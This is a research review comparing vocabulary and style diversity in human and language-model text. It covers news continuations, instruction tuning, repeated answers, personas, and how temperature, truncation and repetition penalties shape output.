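A series of studies on one newspaper seems to show that models' vocabulary shrank as developers moved from base models to tuned ones. In *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares collected 13,371 articles that the *New York Times* published after the release of the models they tested. They gave each model a headline and the first three words of the article's lead paragraph, the short summary at the top, and had it continue the text. The six models, four sizes of LLaMA plus Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B, were all base models.

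The journalists had a richer vocabulary than the models. Their MTLD was higher, and distinct words made up 49.1% of their text per 1,000 running words, compared with 42.4–46.6% for the models, counting all forms of a word as one. Instruction tuning can't have caused this gap, because none of the models had undergone it.

Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues calculated the share of distinct words by joining all the paragraphs from each source and cutting the result into stretches of 1,000 words. Human lead paragraphs have about 44 words, judging by the number of sentences and their average length, so each human stretch covers more than 20 articles on different subjects. LLaMA 7B's paragraphs were longer, at about 55 words, so each stretch covered fewer subjects, which probably lowered its score a little. But Falcon wrote the shortest paragraphs and still scored lowest. The journalists also had more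 names and specific terms to use because they knew the whole story, while the models had only a headline.

Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, analysed the same texts with a detailed computer grammar of English and seemingly got the opposite result. The entropy of "lexical types" was 4.73 for the journalists, 4.70 for Falcon, and higher for the other five models, up to 4.88 for LLaMA 13B.

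Lexical types are grammatical classes of words that behave alike in a sentence, rather than distinct words. The noun *law*, for example, belongs to one class in "the law changed" and to another in "there is a law that dogs need licences", where a clause completes its meaning. The grammar lists 44,366 dictionary entries but only 1,398 classes. *Badgers*, *otters*, *foxes* and *hares* would all fall into one broad class of nouns, while *she*, *might* and *not* belong to three different classes. A writer who mentions a new animal in every sentence therefore uses more distinct words but adds hardly any classes.

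Zamaraeva and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but part-of-speech counts by Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues suggest an explanation. The models used fewer nouns than the journalists (17.4–17.9% of their text against 19.7%), but more pronouns (6.1–7.3% against 5.3%) and more auxiliary verbs such as *is* and *have* (5.4–6.0% against 3.8%). The grammar groups the many English nouns into relatively few classes, but it puts *it*, *you* and *we* into separate classes even though English has only a few pronouns. Replacing some nouns with pronouns could therefore raise the entropy of the classes while shrinking the vocabulary.

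Zamaraeva and colleagues also state that the journalists used roughly twice as many different dictionary entries as any one model, but their evidence is too weak to show this. In equal samples of 25,000 sentences, 5,704 entries occurred in the journalists' text but not in LLaMA 7B's, and 2,519 occurred only in LLaMA 7B's. Those counts leave out every entry that both used. If they shared 10,000 entries, for instance, the journalists would have used about 25% more entries than the model (15,704 compared with 12,519).

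In the same texts, the grammatical habits of 12 journalists with at least 100 sentences each differed more from one another than from those of the models, and the models hardly differed from one another. These were base models, so some uniformity existed before tuning. Shared topics may explain part of this uniformity, because every model wrote from the same headlines, while a journalist usually covers only a few subjects.

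### Newer models and a different prompt

In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, published in May 2026, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues extended the series to instruction-tuned models: three sizes of Qwen 2.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and GPT-4o. They used headlines from early 2025 and the same computer grammar. The journalists' diversity had barely changed since 2023. The tuned models were less diverse than the old base models in their sentence constructions and, more clearly, in their grammatical classes of words, where the old base models had scored above the journalists.

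This is good evidence that the newer models write more uniform news prose under these conditions. The researchers again counted classes rather than distinct words, so the result is of little use for judging vocabulary. It also can't isolate the effect of tuning, because the models, their sizes and their training data all changed together.

The prompt also changed, and that may matter most. The base models continued from a headline and three words. The tuned models were told to act as a professional journalist and write one paragraph of two or three sentences, with no title or bullet points. Sentence fragments fell from 10–13% of the base models' output to 2% of the tuned models', and sentences of 15 tokens or fewer fell from 35–39% to 1–4%. Human journalists were much closer to the base models on both measures. The tuned models' prompt could have caused much of this difference even without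 instruction tuning.

The older models may also have written in genres other than news. They used *you*, *we* and conversational words more heavily than the newer models did, sometimes in quoted speech. A headline and three words can begin an interview or a reader's letter as easily as a news report. Text that mixes genres will contain more grammatical classes, but this may not make its style richer.

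Other differences between the models could have affected the result in either direction. The older models ran with a repetition penalty of 1.1 and the newer ones with 1.05, and a stronger penalty favours words that have not yet appeared. But most of the newer models were larger, and Guo and colleagues found that the variety of words in stories rose with model size across the Qwen 2.5 family. Part of the decline was in punctuation, which the grammar also sorts into classes. GPT-4o, for example, used very few dashes, semicolons or quotation marks.

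### The same model before and after tuning

Proskurina and colleagues avoided most of these problems in their experiment with multiple-choice questions by giving both versions of each model the same prompt and sampling settings. Each version gave five explanations of up to 100 tokens for each question, and the table compares their diversity. Each arrow points from the base model's number to the tuned version's, and higher numbers mean more diversity.

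| Model and questions | Difference between explanations (1 − Self-BLEU) | Share of distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, school science | 0.695 → 0.598 | 0.694 → 0.669 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, academic subjects | 0.671 → 0.628 | 0.679 → 0.687 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, common sense | 0.734 → 0.654 | 0.751 → 0.717 |
| Mistral-7B, school science | 0.813 → 0.626 | 0.701 → 0.673 |
| Mistral-7B, academic subjects | 0.803 → 0.626 | 0.731 → 0.674 |
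| Mistral-7B, common sense | 0.833 → 0.745 | 0.719 → 0.750 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school science | 0.783 → 0.720 | 0.704 → 0.697 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, academic subjects | 0.795 → 0.719 | 0.721 → 0.702 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, common sense | 0.814 → 0.773 | 0.709 → 0.731 |

The explanations for a given question became more alike in all nine comparisons. The share of distinct word pairs fell in six and rose in three, although Qwen's small rise on academic subjects was not statistically significant.

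The right-hand column shows the share of distinct word pairs across all five explanations together, so it mixes repetition within explanations with repetition between them. On the common-sense questions, Mistral's and Llama's explanations had more wording in common after tuning, yet the share of distinct pairs still rose, probably because each explanation repeated itself less. When the researchers compared only explanations of equal length that supported the same answer, the share rose by about 0.05 for both models and hardly changed for Qwen. This is indirect evidence that tuning can increase variety within an explanation, and a direct measurement would be better.

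Tuning made Qwen far more confident in its answers on academic subjects, but no more accurate. Its accuracy was 71.8% before tuning and 71.7% afterwards, while the entropy of its probabilities for the possible answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.430 to 0.131. Greater knowledge, which might be expected to make a model's explanations more consistent, therefore doesn't account for the change.

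Kang and colleagues found the same loss of variety in a different task. They wanted programs that could stand in for human users, so they had models write the next comment in 1,024 Reddit discussions, eight times each. In the six base models with tabulated results, Self-BLEU was between 0.009 and 0.015, so the eight comments shared very little wording. In the tuned versions, it ranged from 0.055 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.314 for Qwen3-14B. The share of distinct word pairs across the eight comments fell from 0.95–0.96 in the base models to 0.78–0.93 in the tuned versions.

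The difference between base and tuned models may be even larger than these figures indicate, because the researchers removed exact duplicates before scoring. But the study's design makes it hard to attribute the whole difference to tuning. Base models received only the discussion, ending with a username, and continued the text, whereas tuned models received instructions to simulate that user, which is a different task. The researchers also did not adjust the scores for length.

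These figures have no human equivalent because each discussion had only one real next comment. Kang and colleagues did compare all the real comments with all the generated ones using MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when two collections cover the same range of meaning and style. The base models scored 0.96–0.97 and the tuned models 0.41–0.90. As a collection, the base models' comments were therefore closer to those of Reddit users, but this is weak evidence about vocabulary in particular.

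The researchers repeated the test on four other sets of conversations, including people's messages to chatbots and dialogues about planning a trip. Across all five sets, the tuned version had the higher Self-BLEU in 29 of 30 comparisons. The exception was Mistral-Small-24B on WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, where tuning apparently made the attempts more varied in wording but more similar in meaning. Self-BLEU fell from 0.090 to 0.060 and the share of distinct word pairs rose from 0.89 to 0.93, while embedding similarity rose from 0.52 to 0.58.

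In a further experiment, Kang and colleagues had a base model write several candidate comments and a tuned model choose one without editing it. On Reddit, Self-BLEU was 0.034 when the base version of Qwen3-14B wrote the comments and the tuned version chose among them, and 0.279 when the tuned version did both. Selection by a tuned model therefore did little to reduce variety as long as another model wrote the comments. Preference training also favours some answers over others, but it does so repeatedly and changes the model that writes them.

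### What each stage of training adds

Instruction tuning has at least two stages, which may have different effects. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared models that had only learned from example answers with models that had also been through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the classic form of preference training. The RLHF models handled unfamiliar kinds of input better, but their output was considerably less diverse in both wording and meaning. Because both groups had already had some tuning, the result shows the effect of the last stage, not the full difference between a base model and an instruction-tuned one.

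Guo and colleagues got a different answer about words. Their benchmark covers five tasks, from translation to story writing, and six families of models with around 7 billion parameters. They measured three kinds of diversity over outputs from 10,000 prompts per task:

- For words, they averaged the shares of distinct single words, pairs and triples, always using samples of 40,000 so that length would not distort the result.
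- For grammar, a program drew a tree of the grammatical links in each sentence, and the score was the average difference between trees.
- For meaning, they averaged the distance between sentence embeddings.

When continuing a story from a Reddit prompt, people wrote more diversely than the tuned models on all three. In dialogue, the models used more varied words than the human reference text, but that text came from scripted conversations for learners of English, which deliberately keep to everyday subjects.

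To see when diversity changes, the researchers followed OLMo, whose developers publish copies of the model from many points in its training. Before training, it produced random tokens, so its lexical diversity was extremely high. Diversity had fallen sharply by the time the model had processed 2 billion tokens, then kept rising slowly until base training ended. Training on example answers made almost no difference. Preference training then made the model's words more varied and its grammar less varied.

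The other families showed much the same pattern. Their tuned versions wrote stories with more varied words than the base versions did, but with less varied sentence structures and somewhat less varied meanings. Instruction tuning can therefore increase one kind of diversity while reducing others, even on a single task. The three kinds of diversity were only loosely related in this benchmark. Lexical diversity had a correlation of 0.13 with grammatical diversity and −0.14 with diversity of meaning.

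Guo and colleagues suggest that their disagreement with Kirk and colleagues comes from the choice of task, but the choice of texts may matter just as much. The benchmark uses only one story from each prompt, so it cannot measure repetition between answers to the same prompt. Its results are therefore compatible with those of Proskurina and colleagues, who compared repeated answers to one question.

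These results are also compatible with the newspaper series, because the two studies use the phrase "lexical diversity" for different things. Guo and colleagues counted words and word sequences and found an increase, while Gude and colleagues counted grammatical classes and found a decrease. Both studies found less variety of sentence structures in tuned models, which they measured in similar ways.

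The researchers suspect that tuning widened the vocabulary of the pooled stories because the preference-training data had a varied vocabulary. Another possible explanation is that the base models repeated themselves more, since base models easily fall into loops at low temperatures. Scores for single stories would help separate the two explanations, because a loop lowers the diversity of the story it occurs in.

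### Grammar and style

Tuning also seems to change how often a model uses certain sentence patterns. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues compared human and model texts that started from the same prompts. The models included base and tuned versions of Llama 3. Models differed systematically from people in grammar and rhetoric, and the tuned versions differed more than the base versions. For example, models used participial clauses, as in "The plane crashed, killing all on board", more often than people did. They also used more nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as *reduction* or *awareness*.

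The newspaper studies are consistent with the idea that instruction tuning encourages participial clauses. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that base models used fewer of these clauses than journalists did, with an average of 1,116 in 25,000 sentences compared with 1,736. When Gude and colleagues ran the analysis on tuned models, the models used one such participial construction more than the journalists did, and it was among the patterns that most clearly distinguished the two groups. Changes in prompt and model family could have contributed to this reversal.

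### A study that found no significant difference

Mahapatra (2026) argues in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* that tuning is not the source of the recognisable AI style. Thirteen of the study's 17 models each wrote 1,000 texts in response to 15 requests for expository essays, on subjects such as remote work and renewable energy. Mahapatra trained the other four for a separate experiment. For each of 24 features, Mahapatra divided the frequency in a model's texts by the frequency in a large sample of training data. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both.

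| | Mean ratio, base | Mean ratio, tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | 0.46 |

None of the four differences is statistically significant. Mahapatra concludes that tuning does not make the style worse, and that the kind of text users request is a better explanation. Training data include stories, forum posts and computer code, whereas a request for an analysis calls for formal exposition, which has more headings and more phrases like "in conclusion" whoever writes it. Once a text contains a feature such as a heading or list item, another becomes more likely.

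The phrase "delve into" appeared about 178 times as often in text generated by the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had no instruction tuning, as in the training sample.

But the table cannot show that tuning has no effect. The mean ratio rose in three of the four pairs, and in OLMo it rose thirteenfold. Even a rise that large can be statistically insignificant when a single feature dominates the average. Tuned OLMo used headings about 2,097 times as often as its training sample, and that ratio accounts for more than four-fifths of its mean of 104.60. With 24 features that vary so widely, the test could miss a large and consistent change. The Mistral pair also mixes versions, comparing version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the tuned one.

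The 24 features also have little to do with the range of a model's vocabulary. They are punctuation marks, stock words and phrases such as "robust" and "in conclusion", words that hedge or apologise, and formatting such as lists and headings. Removing all of them from a model's writing would leave its type-token ratio almost unchanged. So the study does not really contradict the findings of Proskurina and colleagues, who measured how much wording repeated answers share.

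Mahapatra's separate experiment does bear on variety, because it raises next-token entropy instead of lowering it. Mahapatra trained four versions of a small model on the same text, with different rewards for spreading probability over more tokens. From no reward to the strongest, the study's vocabulary diversity score tripled from 0.018 to 0.054, and the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 0.28 to 0.80. Mahapatra counts this as a success, but perplexity on ordinary text also rose, from 48 to 787. The model had become far worse at predicting what people write, so much of the new variety may be noise. Self-BLEU between the model's texts rose slightly, from 0.232 to 0.267, so by this measure the version with the widest vocabulary also wrote the most similar texts.

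## How alike separate texts are: repeated answers and pooled collections

Instruction tuning makes a model's answers to one prompt more alike, but comparing a model with its earlier version doesn't show whether model texts are more alike than human texts. To test that, researchers either give one model the same prompt many times and compare its answers with each other, or pool texts from several models and compare the collection with one written by many people.

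Both designs are open to the objection that they usually compare texts by many people with texts by only one model or a few. The variance of a collection is the average variance within each author's texts plus the variance between the authors' averages. Suppose that, on some scale of style, each person's texts have a variance of 1 and people's averages have a variance of 3. Fifty essays by fifty people then have a variance of about 4. Fifty essays by one model that varies as much as each person does have a variance of about 1, so the model looks four times as uniform. Smith and colleagues' comparison of models with student essays is open to this objection.

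### Words and phrases in pooled text

*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, by Cory Massaro, compares 8 million words from a variety of models with 8 million words randomly sampled from the human writing in the same public dataset. Massaro counted the distinct words and the distinct sequences of two, three and four words in each collection. Massaro also reports the Zipf exponent, which is higher when a few words or phrases account for more of the text.

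| Sequence | Distinct share, models | Distinct share, people | Zipf exponent, models | Zipf exponent, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 0.6% | 1.5% | 1.97 | 1.59 |
| Two words | 16.5% | 25.5% | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Three words | 47.3% | 65.6% | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Four words | 68.8% | 88.7% | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The human collection contained 122,758 distinct words and the model collection 46,260. About 31% of the four-word sequences in the model text repeated an earlier one, compared with 11% in the human text.

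Massaro concludes that the frequency curves of models and people diverge more as word sequences get longer. The ratio between the curves' exponents does rise, from 1.2 for single words to 2.1 for four-word sequences. But the difference between the exponents is largest for single words, at 0.38, and stays between 0.18 and 0.20 for longer sequences.

Massaro does not describe matching the collections by prompt or subject, and a collection that covers fewer subjects will have fewer distinct words and more repeated phrases, whoever writes it. Misspellings and unusual names may also have enlarged the human vocabulary. When Massaro left out everything that occurred only once, the difference in exponents fell by half for single words, to 0.19, and from 0.20 to 0.13 for four-word sequences, so the result for phrases depends a little less on such rare items.

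### The same words in a more repetitive order

Two texts can use the same words equally often and still differ in how much they repeat phrases. "Cats chase dogs, cats chase dogs" and "Cats chase dogs, dogs chase cats" each contain three words twice, so both have a word-frequency entropy of 1.58 bits. Of the five adjacent word pairs in each, three are distinct in the first text and all five in the second. A compression program such as gzip can compress the repeated phrase in the first text, while word-frequency entropy ignores word order.

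Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, found this pattern in single texts. They used Reinhart and colleagues' collection, in which people and models continue the same passages. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and base and tuned versions of two Llama models. Because compression depends on length, they kept only texts of 466–489 words. Average word-frequency entropy was broadly similar for models and people, but the models' texts compressed further. The GPT models had comparatively high lexical diversity, so their extra repetition was mainly in how they arranged words.

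Some of the difference may come from base models that got stuck repeating text. The models' scores had a long tail of highly compressible texts, and the tuned Llama models were closer to people than the base versions. But that repetition can't explain the result for the two GPT models, since both are instruction-tuned.

Entropy depends mostly on common words, so the similar entropy is compatible with the much smaller vocabulary in Massaro's model collection. If the 76,498 additional types in the human collection occurred once each, they would make up about 1% of its running words and add about 0.2 bits of entropy, compared with a total of around 10 bits for a large English collection. A collection can therefore lose more than half of its distinct words with little change in entropy. Separately, both studies found more repeated phrases in model text, one within single texts and the other across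 a whole collection.

The difference in compression also depends on length. In the continuations, it widened after about 20 sentences, as the models' texts kept becoming more compressible and the human texts levelled off. Hadad and colleagues also compared 9,279 Wikipedia articles with their counterparts in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia in which the model Grok rewrites and expands Wikipedia's articles. Grokipedia's words were more evenly spread, but its text compressed further, and the gap became clear at around 50 sentences. But among short social media posts, those by AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for such agents, were slightly less compressible than people's posts on Reddit. A study that used only short texts could therefore miss the repetition.

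### Many answers to one question

Asking the same question repeatedly keeps the subject constant. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Artificial Hivemind* with 100 open-ended questions selected from real conversations with chatbots. Their study covers more than 70 models, and the main results concern 25, each of which answered every question 50 times. The researchers measured the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings.

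For 79% of the combinations of model and question, the average similarity between the model's answers was above 0.8. Answers by different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71–0.82 depending on the pair of models. Some shared whole phrases. Asked to describe a range of phone cases, both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Qwen gave the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, which is less surprising because one company made both.

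Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers, but for scale they report a similarity of 0.1–0.2 between answers to different questions. Answers to the same question can very easily exceed that, since anyone who answers a question about phone cases will mention phones and cases.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from the original answers of 43 models. They compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question, such as one comparing time to a river and another to a thief. To find these pairs, they grouped the answers' embeddings and, separately, had a model label the main idea in each text. The pairs' median similarity was 0.72 with the first method and 0.70 with the second. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with about 61% of all same-question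 pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests.

Much, but not all, of the similarity in the original study therefore comes from answering the same question. Even the harder test uses only model texts, so its baseline already includes any style the models share. Measuring that shared style would require human answers.

The two teams also disagree about the best-known example in the original study, answers to a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two main clusters, one around a river and a smaller one around a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 of the original team's answers, they found a river in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The remaining answers used various uncommon images. This correction hardly makes the models look more original, but it shows that they can produce other metaphors without special instructions.

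People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a group of people might well favour the same image. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot study to find out, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submitted answers, so they didn't use those answers as a baseline. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

Researchers can use repeated sampling to compare models with each other without human texts. Roongta and colleagues, for example, found large differences in how often models reuse an opening. But only a comparison with human answers can show whether a model that gives the same metaphor 45 times out of 50 is unusually repetitive.

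### Comparing different models with different people

One answer to the many-authors objection is to compare pairs of different models with pairs of different people. Wenger and Kenett did this with three standard creativity tests in *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), which was published in a journal as *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026). They tested 22 models, but their main comparison uses seven, each from a different developer, so that models from one family would not inflate the similarity. The 102 human participants came from Prolific.

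In one test, participants listed creative uses for an everyday object. In another, they wrote a chain of up to 20 words, each suggested by the one before. In the third, they tried to name ten words as unrelated as possible. The table shows the average distance between the complete answers of two models or two people, where 0 means the answers have the same embedding. The effect size is the difference between the averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large.

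| Test | Distance between models | Distance between people | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

Since each pair contains two different models, a single model repeating itself can't explain the gap. The smaller number of models can't explain it either, because the average distance between two members of a group does not systematically rise with the group's size. But the average is less certain than the paper's tiny p-values imply, because seven models form only 21 pairs per prompt and each model appears in six of them. The effect sizes are large enough that this probably doesn't change the conclusion for models of that period, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

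Part of the gap in the first test came from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses, the distance was 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, and the effect size fell from 2.2 to 1.1. The models also shared many more words than the people did, so the similarity in these tests is partly due to vocabulary.

The test of listing ten unrelated words separates diversity within a text from diversity across texts especially well. Models scored higher than people for variety within a list (0.801 against 0.753), but their lists were more similar to each other than people's lists were.

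Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, tested longer texts using 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories based on ideas that others post. For each prompt, they used two human stories of 200–300 words and two stories by each of ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. In 53,240 comparisons, an automatic method judged which of two stories had a plot closer to that of a reference story. In a check of 100 of these comparisons, the method agreed with human judgements 82% of the time, and two human judges agreed with each other 86% of the time.

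When one of the two candidates came from the same source as the reference, a random choice would pick it half the time. For most models, it was picked 80–90% of the time. The rate was lower for Kimi K2.5 (73.9%) and for a small OLMo model trained only on example answers (62.6%). For human writing, it was 30.8%.

These percentages are not quite comparable, because two stories by one model share an author, while the human stories come from many writers on a forum. But the number of authors can't explain the low human figure. When the reference was a human story, both candidates came from a different writer, yet about 69% of the time the model's story was closer to it than the second human story was.

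A model's stories can resemble each person's stories more than people's stories resemble one another. This would happen if human stories scattered in many directions around a common middle and the model always wrote near that middle, because two human stories would be about 1.4 times as far from each other as either is from the middle. Thennal and Hatzel interpret their results for the largest models this way. Zamaraeva and colleagues' finding that journalists' grammar differed more from other journalists' than from the models' is also consistent with this explanation.

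Some of the contrast may come from the choice of human stories. The researchers required at least 100 upvotes, and readers on a fiction forum may reward unexpected plots. To guard against copying, the researchers used only pairs of stories posted within 15 minutes of each other. The judgements concern plots, so they don't measure whether the stories shared vocabulary.

### One person compared with one model

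Combining text from several models directly tests whether the number of authors affects vocabulary. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that journalists used more dictionary entries than any single base model, but not more than all six models combined. In samples of 25,000 sentences each, 1,721 entries occurred only in the journalists' text and 2,398 only in the combined model text.

A few models together can match the vocabulary of a newsroom, at least by this measure. The result may depend on how the sample was made, because six models that continue the same headline will invent different names and details. These were also base models from 2023. Massaro's model collection also came from several models, but had a far smaller vocabulary than the human one. Differences in prompts, subjects and tuning could explain why the two studies disagree.

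The variance example requires a different comparison, between one model's texts and one person's. *Beyond "AI Language"* (Rudnicka and Juzek, 2026) briefly reports such a comparison. The model texts were essays by models from 2024 and 2026, about 1,000 per model on each of four topics, such as climate and maths anxiety. The human texts were opinion posts from Reddit and a set of Reuters texts grouped by author. One person's texts varied more than one model's, and people also differed more from each other than models did.

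If that holds up, the many-authors objection explains only part of the gap. But the comparison is biased towards this result. Each model wrote all its essays on a topic from the same prompt, at a fairly low temperature of 0.5. The people were not answering a shared prompt, and anyone's posts about ten different disputes will vary more than ten answers to one question.

Rudnicka and Juzek also show that models differ from one another. In essays on health misinformation, Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 30,600 contractions such as *don't* per million words, while GPT-5.4 Mini used about 1,200. A collection of essays from both models would look more varied in this respect than a collection from either alone, for the same reason that a collection by many people looks more varied than one person's work.

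Massaro compared two memoirs. *The Inner Life of an AI* (2022) is a book of text by ChatGPT that Forrest Xiao prompted and assembled. It has about 31,000 words, of which 2,316 are distinct. An excerpt of nearly the same length from *The Education of Henry Adams*, by the American historian, has 4,666 distinct words. About 24% of the four-word sequences in ChatGPT's book repeat an earlier one, compared with 1% in the Adams excerpt. Each memoir has a single author, so the number of authors can't explain these differences. However, neither author is very representative, since this was an early chatbot and Adams was an unusually accomplished writer.

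None of these studies asked one person the same question fifty times. A person would remember earlier answers and might deliberately change the next one or give up trying, whereas a model normally starts each answer with no record of the others. To reduce this difference, researchers could give the model its earlier answers or leave months between a person's attempts.

Thennal and Hatzel tried something close to the first option. They had the models write in turn, showed each one all the earlier model stories in its group, and asked for a story as different as possible. Stories by the same model became less alike, but they were still mostly closer to each other than to stories by other models. Model stories also remained much closer to one another than to human ones. Lack of memory is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the similarity in plots.

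### Personas and varied prompts

A model might also come closer to a population of writers if its instructions varied. Wenger and Kenett tested a weaker version of this idea by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In the test with everyday objects, the average distance between models rose from 0.459 to 0.503 when the researchers used the prompt to ask for imaginative answers, and to 0.576 when they also described a creativity assessment and promised $200 for the highest score. They call the improvement slight, although it closes about two-fifths of the gap to the human score of 0.738.

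A prompt that asked for bland, unoriginal answers also raised the distance, to 0.492, so some of the gain may come from any unusual instruction rather than from the request for creativity.

Schaeffer and colleagues gave 15 models five reworded requests for metaphors on 12 topics. One request told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With this persona, the embeddings of the pooled answers spread over more dimensions, and a measure of that spread rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the researchers could classify.

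The number of ideas changed much less, rising only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. This measure is the number of equally common ideas that would give the same entropy. The share of answers that the researchers could not classify also roughly doubled, which makes both results about ideas uncertain. A persona can evidently make the wording and imagery more varied without adding many new ideas. *IDEAFix* (2026), a study of prompts for creative problem-solving, similarly found that specific briefs and prompting strategies made individual ideas more novel, but that the models' solutions as a group still leaned heavily towards digital technology.

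In both Wenger and Kenett's test and the poet experiment, every model received the same instructions, so the fifty answers written as an imaginary poet represent only one kind of author. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) does use different personas, and its title states the result, but people wrote the final stories with the AI's help. A direct test would use a separate persona for each of a model's fifty answers, perhaps based on the age, education and interests of fifty real writers, and compare the answers with what those writers wrote for the same prompt.

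## Experiments with temperature, truncation and penalties

Researchers who compare a model with people have to run the model at particular settings, such as temperature and repetition penalty, which change its probabilities before the software draws each token. In an experiment by Dubois and colleagues, a small change of setting moved a base model from well below people on lexical diversity to well above them. Temperature hardly affects some instruction-tuned models, however.

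### How temperature and truncation change the probabilities

A model gives each possible next token *i* a score, s_i. Temperature, T, divides all the scores before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ exp(s_j / T)

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Dividing the scores by T has the same effect as raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so they add up to 1. The table shows the effect on three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

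| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token | Next-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.64 bits |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.20 bits |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 1.39 bits |

At a temperature of 1, the software samples from the model's unmodified probabilities. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Most software treats a temperature of 0 as greedy decoding, which means choosing the most likely token every time.

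Truncation removes unlikely tokens from the draw. Top-k keeps the *k* likeliest tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. If K is the group that remains, each token in it gets the probability

p_i / Σ p_j, with the sum over the tokens in K

and every other token gets 0. At a temperature of 1, a top-k of 2 removes the third token in the example and leaves the others with 0.73 and 0.27. A top-p of 0.9 does the same, because the first two probabilities add up to 0.91. At a temperature of 1.5 they add up to only 0.85, so a top-p of 0.9 would keep all three tokens, provided that the software applies temperature first, as it usually does.

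Unlike top-k, top-p adjusts the number of tokens it keeps to the model's confidence. After "the United States of", the most likely token might have a probability of 0.99. A top-k of 50 still keeps 49 other tokens, nearly all of them wrong, while a top-p of 0.95 keeps only the most likely one.

Truncation matters because a vocabulary contains so many unsuitable tokens. If one token fits the sentence and 100,000 others don't, each with a score 15 points lower, the unsuitable tokens have a combined probability of 3% at a temperature of 1, 11% at 1.1 and 82% at 1.5. A modest rise in temperature can therefore turn readable text into nonsense.

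### How the three penalties differ

All three penalties lower the scores of tokens that have already occurred. In these formulas, c_i is the number of times token *i* has occurred so far.

- A repetition penalty, θ, rescales the score of any used token. A positive score becomes s_i / θ and a negative one becomes s_i × θ.
- A frequency penalty, *f*, subtracts an amount for every use, so the score becomes s_i − f × c_i.
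- A presence penalty, *a*, subtracts one fixed amount from any used token, so the score becomes s_i − a, however often the token has occurred.

In the example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first token starts with a probability of 0.67. If only that token has occurred, the penalties change its probability as follows:

| | After one use | After three uses | After ten uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition penalty of 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
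| Frequency penalty of 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Presence penalty of 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A frequency penalty makes words such as *the* less likely as the text goes on, even though any long text needs them repeatedly. It has the same effect on commas and full stops, which are also tokens.

The effect of a repetition penalty depends on the size of the raw scores, so a penalty that looks slight can have a strong effect. Scores of 22, 21 and 20 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. But a repetition penalty of 1.05 lowers a score of 2 by about 0.1 and a score of 22 by about 1. If the penalty applies only to the first token, that token's probability falls to 0.64 when its score was 2 and to 0.41 when its score was 22.

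Dubois and colleagues give a different formula that raises the probability of a used token to the power 1/θ. Because probabilities are below 1, this would make used tokens more likely when θ is above 1. The error is probably only in the paper, because they generated their texts with Hugging Face's standard software, which rescales the scores instead.

### A base model under 37 settings

The experiment used the base version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which generated one text of up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts at each of 37 settings. One setting was plain sampling, with a temperature of 1 and no truncation or penalty, and each of the others changed one thing. The human texts correspond to the same prompts. Each score below is the average of the scores for individual texts. Perplexity, in the last column, is low when a text is easy for a model to predict.

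| | MTLD | Simpson's index | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.6 | 0.0066 | 14.3 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 38.5 | 0.0087 | 4.1 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 70.2 | 0.0073 | 11.1 |
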